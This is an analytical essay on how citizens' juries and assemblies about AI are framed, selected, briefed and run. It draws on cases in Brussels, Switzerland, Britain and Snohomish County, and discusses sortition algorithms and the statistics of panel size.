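In 2024 researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel held a citizens' jury as part of a study of whether AI could share out electricity during a brownout, when there is not enough for every household. They held it at the earliest possible moment, before anyone had built the system. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) are unusually frank about what went wrong with their jury.

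FARI, a Brussels AI institute that supported the project, issued the public invitation, *Shape the Future* (2024). The question was, "How should artificial intelligence decide on the distribution of energy in the future?" About 100 people volunteered after campaigns online and in the street. An outside organisation selected 20 of them with a sortition algorithm so that they would resemble the region's population. Only 14 came to the first of the eight-hour sessions, 12 to the second and nine to the last.

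Jurors spent about a third of the time learning from an information folder and two expert witnesses, a computer scientist and a legal scholar. The organisers could have invited members of local energy-sharing schemes as witnesses but did not, partly for practical reasons and partly because of their assumptions about who counts as an expert. The jurors identified 29 types of household and prioritised five. They also wrote short stories about good or bad futures with the system, and the organisers illustrated the stories with an AI image generator.

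In one exercise, jurors had to choose which of two fictional household types should have priority during a brownout. They had very little information about either, and the hypothetical task became emotional. The jurors talked about solidarity and vulnerability, and came to doubt whether an AI system could handle some of these choices.

The jurors had little opportunity to pursue that doubt. Early in the planning, the researchers had told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should be used at all. The researchers thought this was a legitimate question, but their project was about AI. One juror wrote in a questionnaire that the process was biased, mainly because there was "no debate about if AI is necessary". Pop Stefanija later raised the same question in *Ana Pop Stefanija*, her interview with Rogliano. She says that even people had struggled with these decisions,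 and asks whether technology should make them.

The jury produced seven principles. The AI system must meet everyone's primary needs, redistribute electricity in favour of disadvantaged people, and check a household's situation before cutting it off. It must also exclude certain discriminatory data, collect as little data as possible, allow audits in plain language, and take users' objections into account. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that the result looks like the abstract lists that experts write.

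They judge their jurors a little too harshly. The last four principles would fit almost any AI system, but the first three are about electricity, and the rule against cutting off a household without checking would exclude some designs. The principle about primary needs is weaker than it looks, because it doesn't cover what to do when there is too little electricity to meet everyone's needs. The jurors' ranking of households only partly resolves this.

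The lack of debate about whether to use AI came from the framing, which the organisers could easily have changed. They had adopted guidance ethics, an approach that considers how to introduce a technology into society but not whether to use it. They had also told the jurors to produce guiding principles, which the jurors did. If the organisers had asked how Brussels should share out electricity during a shortage, jurors could have compared AI with simpler methods, such as cutting off each district for an hour at a time.

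Other problems arose because the system was imaginary, with no data, algorithm or plan for its use. Jurors kept asking how it would make decisions and what information it would need, and the organisers could not tell them. The organisers might have done better to describe two or three possible designs in detail for the jurors to compare. That would have made the discussion more concrete, but it would also have given the researchers even more control over the options.

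Some of the faults are common to citizens' juries in general, including the reliance on volunteers and the pressure to agree. Jurors also depend on experts and facilitators they did not choose. The work is also slow. The Brussels project took about nine months, including four months of preparation and three of analysis.

It is less clear why so many jurors dropped out. Pop Stefanija and Heyman treat this as a common problem with long participatory projects, but the South Korean panel met for four days, one more than the Brussels jury, and lost only seven members after its orientation day. The Korean members knew that the president had promised to accept their decision. In Brussels, no decision depended on the jury's answer, which may have made jurors more willing to miss another eight-hour session.

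### Who should write the question

Better framing can't make a question completely neutral. CAST's *Climate Change Citizens Assemblies* cites research in which people responded differently to "global warming" and "climate change". Similarly, "software that detects fraud" sounds more reliable than "software that flags claims", though both could describe the same product.

Brancaforte and Pfeffer explain what different groups contribute when they help write the question. Officials know when a decision is due and who has the authority to make it, and they are more likely to take an interest in the results. But if they control the wording, the question may matter less to the public. Scientists and policy experts know the subject but may miss the moral dilemma. Campaigners can raise neglected concerns but may make the process look biased. For Scotland's climate assembly, a group of politicians,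 interest groups, academics and participation specialists agreed on the question. A similar group could write questions about AI, though a company hoping to sell the system should not have a vote on the wording.

Jurors can also choose the question themselves. The Scottish Learning Disabilities Observatory's *Choosing a Jury Question* describes how a jury of people with learning disabilities chose theirs in three stages, which made the task less overwhelming. Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, has a permanent council of 24 citizens that sets the agenda for separate panels and checks what happens to their recommendations. A standing council could be useful for AI because it could react when a new system appears. However, members who choose their own subject may pick one that no official has to make a decision about.

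Whoever writes the question also has to decide how broad it should be. A broad question gives members more freedom, but several climate assemblies that received one produced well over a hundred proposals, and the public can't easily check what a government has done about so many. A narrow question usually produces more detailed and usable advice, but it can frustrate members who think the real problem lies elsewhere.

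If some subjects are off limits, the organisers should say so. Involve's *Clear purpose*, a British standard for citizens' assemblies, requires organisers to state at the start what is out of scope or cannot change. If the Brussels organisers had done this, some people might have objected or stayed at home, but nobody would have discovered the limit halfway through.

Jurors also get confused when a question hides what the organisers want to know. Carson gives the example of an Australian council that asked a jury how to manage the Noosa River better. The council wanted to know whether it should take over managing the river, but the wording did not make this clear, and jurors got caught up in debating how well the river was already managed.

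### One question in several wordings

A city that is considering the claims software described above could put the question to a jury in many ways.

| Wording | Why it is weak or strong |
|---|---|
| "What should the city do about AI?" | Weak. It covers everything from chatbots to fraud detection, so jurors would spend much of their time choosing a subject. |
| "How should AI choose which benefit claims to investigate?" | Weak. It takes the use of AI for granted, as the Brussels question did. |
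| "Is the software accurate enough to buy?" | Weak. It sounds technical, but "enough" conceals a judgement about which mistakes matter most. |
| "How can AI help us catch benefit cheats?" | Weak. It promotes a solution and ignores honest claimants. |
| "Should the city buy the software, and how should it protect claimants' data?" | Weak. It contains two questions, and the second assumes that the answer to the first is yes. |
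| "Under what circumstances, if any, should the city use software to choose which benefit claims to investigate?" | Stronger. It is about a real decision and lets jurors refuse or set conditions. |

The last wording resembles the one used in South Australia. Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024), in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*, also included "if any" when they asked a jury about AI in medicine. Carson reports that some facilitators thought the South Australian question was too close to a yes-or-no question, while others argued that being able to say no had been very important to the jurors. The complaint in Brussels supports the second view. Carson also advises caution with the word "should", because jurors may start making recommendations before they have explored the possibilities, but here the city needs a recommendation.

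Even the stronger wording leaves out the trade-off, so the city should add a short explanation. The city could tell jurors that the council will vote in June on a one-year contract, that the software may find more false claims than staff do now, and that it will also delay payments to some honest people. Before the jury meets, the organisers should try the question on people outside the project. Carson calls this the "barista test", which a question passes if someone who hears it over coffee understands exactly what the jury has to do.

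The city could also leave the software out of the question and ask, "How should we choose which benefit claims to investigate?" Jurors could then recommend hiring more staff or checking claims at random. This is the fairest wording if the council is willing to consider those options. If the council can only accept or reject the contract, asking the narrower question is more honest.

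## Selecting the members

A court can order people to serve on a jury, but the organisers of a citizens' jury on AI can only invite them. Organisers therefore usually select members in two stages. They first invite a large random sample of the population, often thousands of people. They then hold a second draw among those who accept, weighting or constraining it so that the panel matches the population on chosen traits such as age, sex and education.

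The pool of volunteers rarely looks like the population. Typically only 2 to 5% of the people invited respond, and college graduates are more willing than most to take part, as Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues explain in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (2021).

### The Swiss assembly on AI

In November 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland, together with the University of Geneva. According to the EPFL AI Center's final report, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex. A letter asked recipients to complete an online questionnaire about AI and to say whether they would attend for four days over two weekends.

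| Stage | People | University-level education | Political right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a letter | 7,000 | – | – |
| Answered the questionnaire | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| Willing and available for four days | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| Took part | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% |

The last column shows the share of people who placed themselves between 8 and 10 on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), leaving out those who gave no answer.

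The organisers set targets for age, sex, education and political position, then set each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the panel as close to the targets as possible. When somebody declined, the organisers drew a replacement from the other volunteers in the same way.

The assembly had 15 members with university-level education, whereas an unweighted draw from the volunteers would have produced about 20. The number was lower presumably because the organisers based their targets partly on population statistics, and people who answer a letter about AI tend to be better educated than those who don't.

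The political percentages are based on very small numbers. Only 11 volunteers placed themselves on the right, and three of them became members. A fourth would have raised the share from 8.1% to 10.8%, close to the level among all respondents, so the draw did about as well as it could with a panel this small. But it could not ensure that those three were typical of right-wing voters. People on the right who give up two weekends to discuss AI at a university may think differently about it from those who don't, and weighting by political position cannot correct for that.

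The draw also could not balance traits for which nobody had set a target. Members voted regularly, most had enough money, and very few were unemployed. An assembly like this would be a poor guide to how unemployed people feel about software that checks their benefit claims. The organisers had no target for opinions about AI either, although the questionnaire had asked about them. South Korea's committee balanced its panel by opinion of the reactors, and the Swiss could easily have done something similar. Even that would not have reached the people who never replied. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off some of them, who felt they knew too little about AI.

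The assembly agreed on 20 proposals under five headings: the role of the state, access and education, work, the traceability of AI output, and responsible practices. Members wanted a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit compliance with ethical rules, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also proposed a label for work made by humans and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work. No authority had promised to act on the proposals.

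One proposal asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL, the assembly's host, among the possible recipients. Marcel Salathé, whom the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* identifies as the center's co-director, had also given the introductory talk on AI. The members may well have supported this funding without being steered, since 57% of questionnaire respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. That would be easier to believe if another organization had hosted the assembly.

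In an exit survey, 39 members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and their satisfaction with the final report at 10.4. On average, they also reported a more favourable view of AI than before. The shift was statistically significant, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much of it came from the discussion, the speakers or anything else that happened that month. Arnesen, Tai and Serban note that deliberative polls have also increased optimism about AI, though it is unclear how far this varies between groups. Discussion does not always make people more favourable to a technology, as the 2008 American forum on human enhancement showed. Despite their warmer feelings, the Swiss members still wanted AI kept under control. The preamble to their proposals calls AI a "good servant, bad master" and opposes letting it make decisions in people's place.

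### What forty people can represent

Even if everyone invited accepted and the organisers drew members without targets, a small panel could differ a good deal from the population by chance. If a share *p* of the population holds an opinion, the usual 95% margin of error for a panel of *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an evenly divided public and a panel of 40, this is 1.96 × √(0.25/40), or about 15 percentage points either way. The panel could easily contain anywhere from 14 to 26 supporters of a proposal that half the public supports.

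A random draw may also leave out small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population, the chance that none of its members gets one of the 40 places is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

| Panel size | Margin of error on an even split | Chance that a 5% group has no member | Chance that it has one member or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28 points | 54% | 88% |
| 20 | 22 points | 36% | 74% |
| 40 | 15 points | 13% | 40% |
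| 100 | 10 points | 0.6% | 4% |
| 350 | 5 points | Almost nil | Almost nil |

A vote of 24 to 16 in a panel of 40 is therefore weak evidence that most of the public would agree after the same briefing. The two-thirds majority in South Australia's second jury is stronger evidence because that jury was larger, and the same is true of the result from the South Korean panel of 471. These margins account only for chance, not for the bias that arises because some kinds of people refuse more often. A bigger panel does not reduce that bias.

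Quotas help with the traits they cover. If a group makes up 5% of the population, organisers can reserve two of 40 places for it, which removes the 13% risk that random selection would leave it out. But they cannot do this for every trait that might matter, and *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens’ assemblies and similar innovations* (2023) argues that dividing a complex population into categories does not reduce the sample size needed to represent it. Quotas on single traits also do not control how those traits combine. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that a panel with the right number of women and the right number of young people may still have too few young women.

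When a jury's main job is to find good reasons and workable conditions, the last two columns of the table matter more than the margin of error. A jury doesn't need exactly the right number of night-shift workers to learn how a piece of software affects them, but having more than one helps, because a single member may be shy or have unusual views.

### Quotas and equal chances

Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection whenever the pool is unbalanced, although people often defend sortition on the ground that everyone has the same chance. In the Swiss case, about 87 of the 177 volunteers had university-level education and about 90 did not. A draw with equal chances would have given each volunteer a 23% chance of one of the 40 places. With a quota for education alone, a draw that always seats 15 people from the first group and 25 from the second gives them chances of 17% and 28%.

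Finding a panel that meets every quota is a hard computing problem when six or seven traits must be balanced at once. An older program, Legacy, chose members one at a time, picking at random from the volunteers who seemed unlikely to cause a broken quota later. This usually produced a valid panel, but it didn't control each volunteer's chance of being selected. Flanigan and colleagues tested Legacy on data from ten real panels and found that in nine of them, some volunteers had almost no chance. For a panel of 110 drawn from 1,727 volunteers, the average chance was 6.4%, but the lowest was at most 0.03%. The volunteers with very low chances tended to have several traits that were overrepresented in the pool.

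Their own program, Leximin, builds a list of whole panels that meet the quotas and gives each panel a probability. It sets these probabilities to make the lowest selection chance among the volunteers as high as possible, then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on. Finally, it uses the probabilities to draw one panel at random. In the example above, this raised the lowest chance to 2.6%.

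The final draw can take place in public. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned Leximin's result into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and used lottery machines to draw the three digits of the winning panel's number. Volunteers could look up how many of the panels they were on. Someone on 47 of them had a 4.7% chance of being selected. A commissioning body that expects accusations of rigging should consider doing this, because a lottery machine is easier for people to follow than the program that made the list.

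*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes two weaknesses of leximin. It gives only a few of the possible panels any chance of being chosen, so whether one volunteer gets in may depend heavily on whether another does. Volunteers also report their own traits, and in theory those who lie can raise their chance of selection from almost nothing to near certainty. For example, a software company's employee might claim to have left school at 16 if few early school leavers had volunteered.

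De Azevedo and Gölz propose giving every panel that meets the quotas the same probability. This is equivalent to drawing 40 names from a hat, and redrawing all 40 until they meet every quota. Repeating the draw this way would take far too long, but their faster program worked for 78 of 86 real selections. Their method produced panels with a wider variety of trait combinations than Leximin, and under certain assumptions it resists cheating as well as any method can. However, it treated individual volunteers less equally. Across the 47 selections where all the methods could be compared, the lowest chance any volunteer had of being selected averaged 3.4%, against 8.0% with Leximin.

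For a jury on whether to buy a company's product, the newer method's resistance to cheating is a good reason to prefer it, though asking volunteers about their employer and checking a few documents would probably prevent more cheating. Both programs can choose only from people who volunteered. In Switzerland, about 97% of those who received a letter had dropped out before the second draw. Organisers with spare money might do better to send reminders, or extra letters to districts where few people answer, than to worry about which program to use.

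### A cross-section or the people most affected

Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the usual aim as a group of people who are affected by the issue and reflect the region's demographics. Often no panel can do both well. If 5% of a city's adults claim a benefit, a jury of 20 chosen to resemble the city will have about one claimant, and the other 19 jurors will decide how software should treat claimants.

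A strong argument for a cross-section is that everybody has some stake in the decision. Other residents pay for the benefits, may need them one day, and have to live with whatever precedent the city sets. A council can also dismiss a panel made up mostly of claimants as an interest group that it could have consulted without paying for a jury. Selecting affected people also requires somebody to decide who counts as affected. Claimants clearly do, but caseworkers, claimants' children and people too discouraged to apply arguably do too, and whoever draws up the list has much influence over the result.

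The public seems to value a mix of members. The Loop's *How minipublics can help democracy* summarises a survey from Northern Ireland in which unionists thought it important that nationalists take part. Respondents generally wanted to include men and women, young and old, and working-class and middle-class people, not only people like themselves.

One reason to give affected people more places is that they bear more of the risk. A wrong flag may leave a claimant unable to pay the rent, while most residents will never notice the software. A lone claimant on a jury also has to explain this to 19 people who may never have filled in the form. *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity* (Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael, 2016) cites research that white, male, highly educated and professional participants often speak more and have more influence, despite organisers' efforts. Matching the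 population's demographics does not address this imbalance, because it seats disadvantaged people without allies. Affected people may also belong to organisations that can keep up the pressure after the jury ends, which Arnstein thought essential.

One remedy is to let people from a disadvantaged group talk among themselves. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009) defend this "enclave deliberation" in *Deliberative democracy and inequality*. Members can compare experiences and work out what they want before they face people who are more confident or articulate. But people who already agree may talk one another into a more extreme position, with nobody there to object. For this reason, Abdullah and colleagues recommend using such groups judiciously and show how to combine them with discussion among a more representative sample.

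Organisers can also draw members only from the people a decision affects. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose "consent assemblies" for cases where a company wants to process people's data, for example to train a generative AI model. A cross-section of those people would decide whether to consent, and on what conditions, for everyone concerned. This suits decisions where one group bears nearly all the risk and organisers have a list of its members. It would be hard to apply to data scraped from the web, because nobody knows whose data is in it. Some people will also object to strangers consenting on their behalf, whoever is selected.

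For the city's claims software, a mixed design is probably best. The city could recruit a jury of 24, reserve eight places for claimants chosen by lot from its records, and let those eight meet for a day before the others join them. It should say that claimants have more places than their share of the population would justify. It should also report how each group voted, because the council would need to know if all eight claimants opposed the purchase and all 16 other jurors supported it. If the council wants a strict cross-section, it can still call several claimants as witnesses, although witnesses leave before the jury writes its conclusions.

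Reserved places are harder to defend when the question concerns a country's rules for AI, because nearly everyone is affected in some way. The South Korean government refused extra places even for people living near nuclear plants, whose special exposure was much easier to establish.

### Pay, childcare and drop-out

A balanced panel may become unbalanced before it meets. Months often pass between selection and the first meeting, and some people fail to turn up. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, looked at drop-out in three American and 22 Canadian assemblies. Members were more likely than others to drop out if they were young, Indigenous or from a racial minority, if their housing was insecure, or if they had little schooling.

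Assos and colleagues think the likely causes are illness, childcare that falls through, sudden demands at work and transport problems, which people with less money find harder to overcome. They did not measure these causes, but if they are right, some remedies are simple. Organisers can pay members, cover travel, provide childcare at the venue, and confirm the dates early enough for people to arrange their shifts. At ECAST's usual rate of $100 for a one-day forum, members of a four-day jury would receive $400, which may not replace a worker's lost wages. If the jury includes benefit claimants, the city should also make sure the payment does not reduce their benefits.

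These measures matter at the invitation stage too. The Swiss assembly accepted only people who could attend all four days, which ruled out many who work at weekends or care for relatives. Its report doesn't separate people who were unavailable from those who weren't interested, so it's unclear how many more would have joined with childcare or different dates. Future organisers should ask people why they decline.

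Because some members will drop out, organisers often choose alternates. Some select a second full panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Others start with a larger panel that includes extra people from groups whose members they expect to drop out. Assos and colleagues developed a program that uses data from past assemblies to estimate how likely each member is to leave, then picks the alternates who would best restore the quotas. In a test on three American assemblies, versions of the program usually did better than simpler methods, though none was best every time. Alternates are of little use after the first day or so because they will have missed too much. A jury like the one in Brussels, which shrank from 14 people to nine after it started, needs to give its members better reasons to stay.

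### Selecting members worldwide

Selection becomes much harder when the population is the whole world. The Swiss organisers could get random addresses from a statistical office, but no single register covers all countries. Many people have no reliable postal service or internet connection, and some cannot read an invitation. Organisers would need interpreters for dozens of languages, and in some countries members might not be safe if they criticised their government.

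A hundred people is also a very small number to represent the world, since each member would stand for about 80 million people. In a simple random draw, a country with 1% of the world's population, roughly Germany's share, would have a 37% chance of having no member. Quotas by continent are feasible, but most countries would still have no member.

The Global Assembly, which discussed climate change around the time of the 2021 UN summit in Glasgow, had no register of the world's population to draw from, so it drew places first and then people. A computer picked 100 points on the globe, with densely populated areas more likely to be chosen. Local organisations near those points then each recruited several candidates, often in person. A second draw chose 100 members from these candidates so that the assembly would resemble the world's population in traits such as sex, age and education, and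 in views on climate change. Members met online, and the local organisations helped them with technology and translation.

This was a sensible way to reach people who could not have been reached by letter. But the second draw could only choose from people the local organisations had approached, and recruiters naturally start with people who are nearby and friendly. An assembly on AI, which several groups have since proposed, could reduce this problem by giving recruiters random starting points and a fixed rule for which doors to knock on. It would also have to find people who have never used a chatbot and persuade them that the subject concerns them.

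## Briefing the members and reaching recommendations

A panel on AI may include a software engineer and somebody who has never used a chatbot, and within a few days both have to know enough to advise a government. They learn mainly from written material and witnesses, so whoever chooses these can influence the result without taking part in the discussion.

### Choosing the witnesses

The organisers of a citizens' jury usually choose the witnesses themselves. This saves time, but members then hear only from people the organisers thought worth inviting. In Brussels, this meant that members heard from nobody in a local energy-sharing scheme. South Korea's committee let the two camps argue their own cases, so each had a reason to expose the other's weak points.

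The Korean method is hard to copy for AI because there are seldom just two camps. With the city's benefit-claims software, the vendor, the finance department, the caseworkers, the claimants and a researcher who studies such systems may all want different things. Giving all five equal time could still favour one side, because the vendor and the finance department might in effect make the same case twice. A small oversight group that includes both supporters and critics of the purchase could approve the witness list and the briefing material. It should also make witnesses say who pays them, since many AI experts work for companies that sell AI.

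Under the OECD's good practice principles for deliberative processes (2020), members should be able to question speakers they have chosen themselves. Organisers have to leave room for this, because members rarely know whom they want to hear until they have heard the first few speakers. The city could keep a quarter of the speaking slots open until the end of the first weekend and promise to send its own staff if members ask for them. Members should also be told what they are not seeing, such as test results a vendor keeps confidential.

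### What lay people can judge

In *Better Together*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied how people with little or no knowledge of machine learning judged a real system that a company had built for Austria's public employment agency to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work. Counsellors were to consider the predictions when deciding what support to offer, but privacy objections put the project on hold in 2021, before the system went live.

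The study had 43 participants, 31 of them in eight small groups and 12 on their own. They could choose from 36 short explanations of the data, how the system worked, its use and its context. They then completed four tasks and decided whether the agency should deploy the system. The groups built a shared understanding and found arguments on both sides. People working alone studied the explanations in more depth and did better on the tasks, but missed having others to talk to.

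The study was small, and its sessions lasted two hours at most, far less than a citizens' jury. Still, it suggests that members should have time to read alone before they discuss anything. Schmude and colleagues also cite research in which lay people preferred visual explanations but performed better with written ones, so organisers should not choose a format just because members like it.

Jurors can also ask good questions about AI. RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology* describes a four-day jury of 25 to 29 members, held in 2018, on when organisations should use automated decision systems. One juror asked how an algorithm could make accurate predictions about a community that its data didn't properly represent. Another asked whether a mostly white and male company would end up with software that favoured white men. Somebody also asked whether machine learning would go "Terminator-style".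 But recognising a doubtful claim is easier than checking it, and the jurors still needed an expert to answer their questions. For any technical claim that could decide the matter, organisers should therefore provide at least two witnesses who don't work together.

### Accuracy or an explanation

In 2018 the British government asked the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute to write guidance on explaining decisions made with AI. To help, the regulator and a patient-safety research centre in Manchester commissioned two citizens' juries, which met in Coventry and Manchester in early 2019. Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days.

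The jurors compared three imaginary AI systems. The first was right 75% of the time and gave full explanations of its decisions, the second was right 85% of the time and gave partial ones, and the third was right 95% of the time and gave none. Jurors chose a system for each of four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which offenders could go on a rehabilitation programme.

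Sabine van der Veer and colleagues published the results in 2021 as *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. For the two medical uses, the jurors preferred accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they considered an explanation at least as important as accuracy. They reasoned that an explanation would help humans find and correct bias, and that people could learn from it and improve their prospects. A rejected applicant, for example, can use an explanation to write a better application, whereas someone having a stroke mainly needs the right treatment.

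"Accuracy" also means different things in stroke diagnosis and recruitment. A scan or the later course of the illness can show whether a patient had a stroke. Nobody can observe how applicants who were never interviewed would have done in the job, so a recruitment system's accuracy may only measure how well it copies earlier recruiters. Jurors therefore had good reason to value accuracy less in recruitment, whether or not they had this in mind.

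The organisers also built the trade-off into the exercise. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple models people can understand often perform as well as opaque ones on structured data such as criminal records. If she is right, the jurors were sometimes asked to choose between accuracy and an explanation when they could have had both. Their answers show which they would put first. But an agency should not take those answers as permission to buy an opaque system for a hospital before looking for an equally accurate one that doctors can understand.

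The RSA's jury suggests another reason for the difference between health care and other uses. Its members broadly supported automated decisions in the National Health Service, and the RSA attributes this largely to their trust in the institution. They worried less about transparency than about their data reaching insurers. They were much more suspicious of facial recognition, because some had little trust in the police. Like the Cumbrian sheep farmers, they judged the technology partly by the record of the people using it. DeepMind, the AI company, paid for this jury, though an advisory board oversaw its methods.

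In their 2020 guidance, the regulator and the Turing Institute told organisations to fit their explanations to the context, in line with the juries' findings. These findings were easy to use because the two bodies had a document to write and a question they could not answer from technical knowledge alone.

In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, brought together 50 people in its Citizens' Biometrics Council to consider when the use of biometric technologies such as facial recognition is acceptable. They met in Bristol and Manchester, then online during the pandemic. Separate workshops gathered the views of disabled people, LGBTQI people and people from ethnic minorities, some of whom face higher risks from these systems. The council made 30 recommendations, including stronger laws, an independent oversight body and minimum standards for the technology, but did not call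 for a ban on all uses.

### Snohomish County's civic assembly

In August 2025 two public broadcasters in Washington state, KNKX and Cascade PBS, reported on how officials in Everett and Bellingham were using ChatGPT. When an elderly Bellingham resident emailed the city to say he could not afford his utility bills, an official pasted the email into ChatGPT and asked for "a sympathetic response", according to HeraldNet's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*. KNKX later reported that a Bellingham employee had prompted an AI tool to steer its answers about a software contract away from one vendor. The city awarded the contract to another firm for $2.7 million, $1 million more than the losing bid.

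Two members of Snohomish County Council, Republican Nate Nehring and Democrat Jared Mead, sponsored a civic assembly, the usual American name for a citizens' assembly. According to Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*, its organiser, Jillian Youngblood of the nonprofit Civic Genius, credits the press reports with starting it. However, HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026) says the council voted 3–1 for the assembly in July 2025, a month before those reports appeared. Perhaps the council approved the method first and the sponsors chose AI as the topic afterwards.

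Five foundations paid for the project. Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, partly to reach people without a permanent address. It then drew a sample balanced by traits such as age, sex, race and part of the county.

Published accounts give the assembly either 40 or 29 members. According to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, the organisers recruited 40 people, 32 came on the first day and 29 helped to produce the final recommendations. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says that 40 residents began work in May, but this seems to be the number recruited, so 29 is the right figure for the assembly that voted. Only three people left after the first day, a much smaller loss than in Brussels.

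Each member received $500 for about 40 hours, and the organisers provided childcare. That is $12.50 an hour, less than Washington's minimum wage.

The members met over three weekends in May and June 2026. On the first weekend, they studied a list of AI tools the county already used. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* names Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read licence plates, and Cora, a tool that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. Some members were surprised, and one asked why they were there if the county was already using these tools. They had come to advise on whether and how to use AI, and found that officials had already made many of the decisions. Their advice could still affect new contracts and the rules for existing tools, but the county should have included the list in the invitation.

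The witnesses included academics in law and computing, a city council member who also worked for Dell, and a former prime minister of Norway who happened to be in town. KNKX's reporter also answered questions about the ChatGPT stories. Another witness, Al Hleileh, heads Civic Marketplace, a company involved in public procurement. He was impressed that the members asked whether a system could be wrong about a particular person, what happens to their data when a vendor is sold, and who is accountable for a decision about a permit or a benefit. His praise appears in an article his company supported, but the questions are good.

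Nobody from the county's staff gave evidence. Several members asked why they could not hear from the people whose work they were writing rules for, and Nehring had recommended sending the IT department. The county executive's office said it kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Staff could have answered questions in public without threatening that independence, though it would be a good reason to keep officials out of the private discussions. Without staff there, the members could read which tools the county had but could not ask the people responsible how often those tools made mistakes. A right to call witnesses, agreed before the first meeting, would have let the members decide for themselves whether to hear from staff.

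On the second weekend, the members acted out scenes, such as a caller with a heart attack trying to get help from an automated phone operator that was slow to understand. They then wrote proposals and stuck comments on one another's drafts. One group wanted the county to stop using any system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, while others thought the limit should be closer to 5%.

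Neither limit would work well unless the members specified which errors count. The fraud software in the earlier example is wrong about 5.05% of claims, so it would easily meet the 15% limit and narrowly miss the 5% limit, even though most of the people it flags are honest. A witness who knew some statistics could have explained this in ten minutes, and the members could then have set separate limits for flagging honest claims and for missing fraudulent ones.

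The sharpest dispute was about the environment. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, complained that the facilitators dismissed members' concerns about data centres and kept returning to the set question. Youngblood answered that they had to keep to the remit and focus on what the county directly controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some argument the organisers added them to the report as an appendix.

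The remit was a fair reason for limiting the discussion, since the council had asked about the county's own use of AI. The argument about control was weaker, because the county clearly had power over data centres. In late June, Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium* that the council had paused data centre development for at least six months to give itself time to write permanent policies. Nothing suggests that the assembly prompted this, but the council was about to decide on data centres just after 29 residents had spent three weekends learning about AI.

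On the last weekend, the assembly passed 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Members unanimously supported a recommendation that the county use AI only if it is the best solution to a problem, considering the scale of the problem and the tool's efficiency, accuracy and accountability. They also wanted humans to make all final decisions, and staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails. If an algorithm's result harms a resident, members said, an employee should check it by hand and offer a way to appeal. The assembly also proposed an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees, which would classify systems by risk and plan how to audit them.

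Some of these recommendations could have come from any list of principles for responsible AI, but many are specific enough for a council to put into an ordinance. Youngblood said different groups had come up with similar ideas, and took this as a sign that the ideas would have broad appeal. That is weaker evidence than she suggests, because the groups heard the same speakers and facilitators moved people between tables.

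The council appears not to have adopted any of the recommendations yet. It was due to receive the report on 8 July, and HeraldNet had reported that the council would respond after public hearings and explain which proposals it would carry out and why. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, reported on 13 July that the council had recognised the assembly's work. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an announcement of an online discussion with Mead and Nehring on 2 November, describes the recommendations but mentions no decision on them, and an announcement promoting the assembly would probably have mentioned a new law if there had been one.

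Less than four months had passed by then, a short time for a council to turn 35 proposals into policy. Mead had warned in June that the council probably could not adopt them all, but said he would be disappointed if members just filed them away. He also admitted that most elected officials, including himself, had little idea how government was using AI; the assembly at least gave them a list of questions to ask.

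### What an 80% threshold does

A panel's voting rule can determine what gets into its report. Danish consensus conferences looked for wording that everybody could accept, while in South Korea a simple majority was enough. Snohomish County's assembly required at least 80%. The table shows what different rules would mean for a panel of 29 in which everybody votes.

| Rule | Votes needed | Members who can block a proposal |
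|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 15 | 15 |
| Two-thirds | 20 | 10 |
| 75% | 22 | 8 |
| 80% | 24 | 6 |
| 90% | 27 | 3 |
| Unanimity | 29 | 1 |

A recommendation needed 80% support, or 24 of 29 votes. A proposal to use AI to help employees, and not to replace an entire department or type of job, received 79%, or 23 votes, and failed by one. If one member abstained, 79% would mean 22 of 28 votes, which is also one short. If one more supporter among the 11 recruits who stayed away or left had voted, the proposal would have had 24 of 30 votes, exactly 80%.

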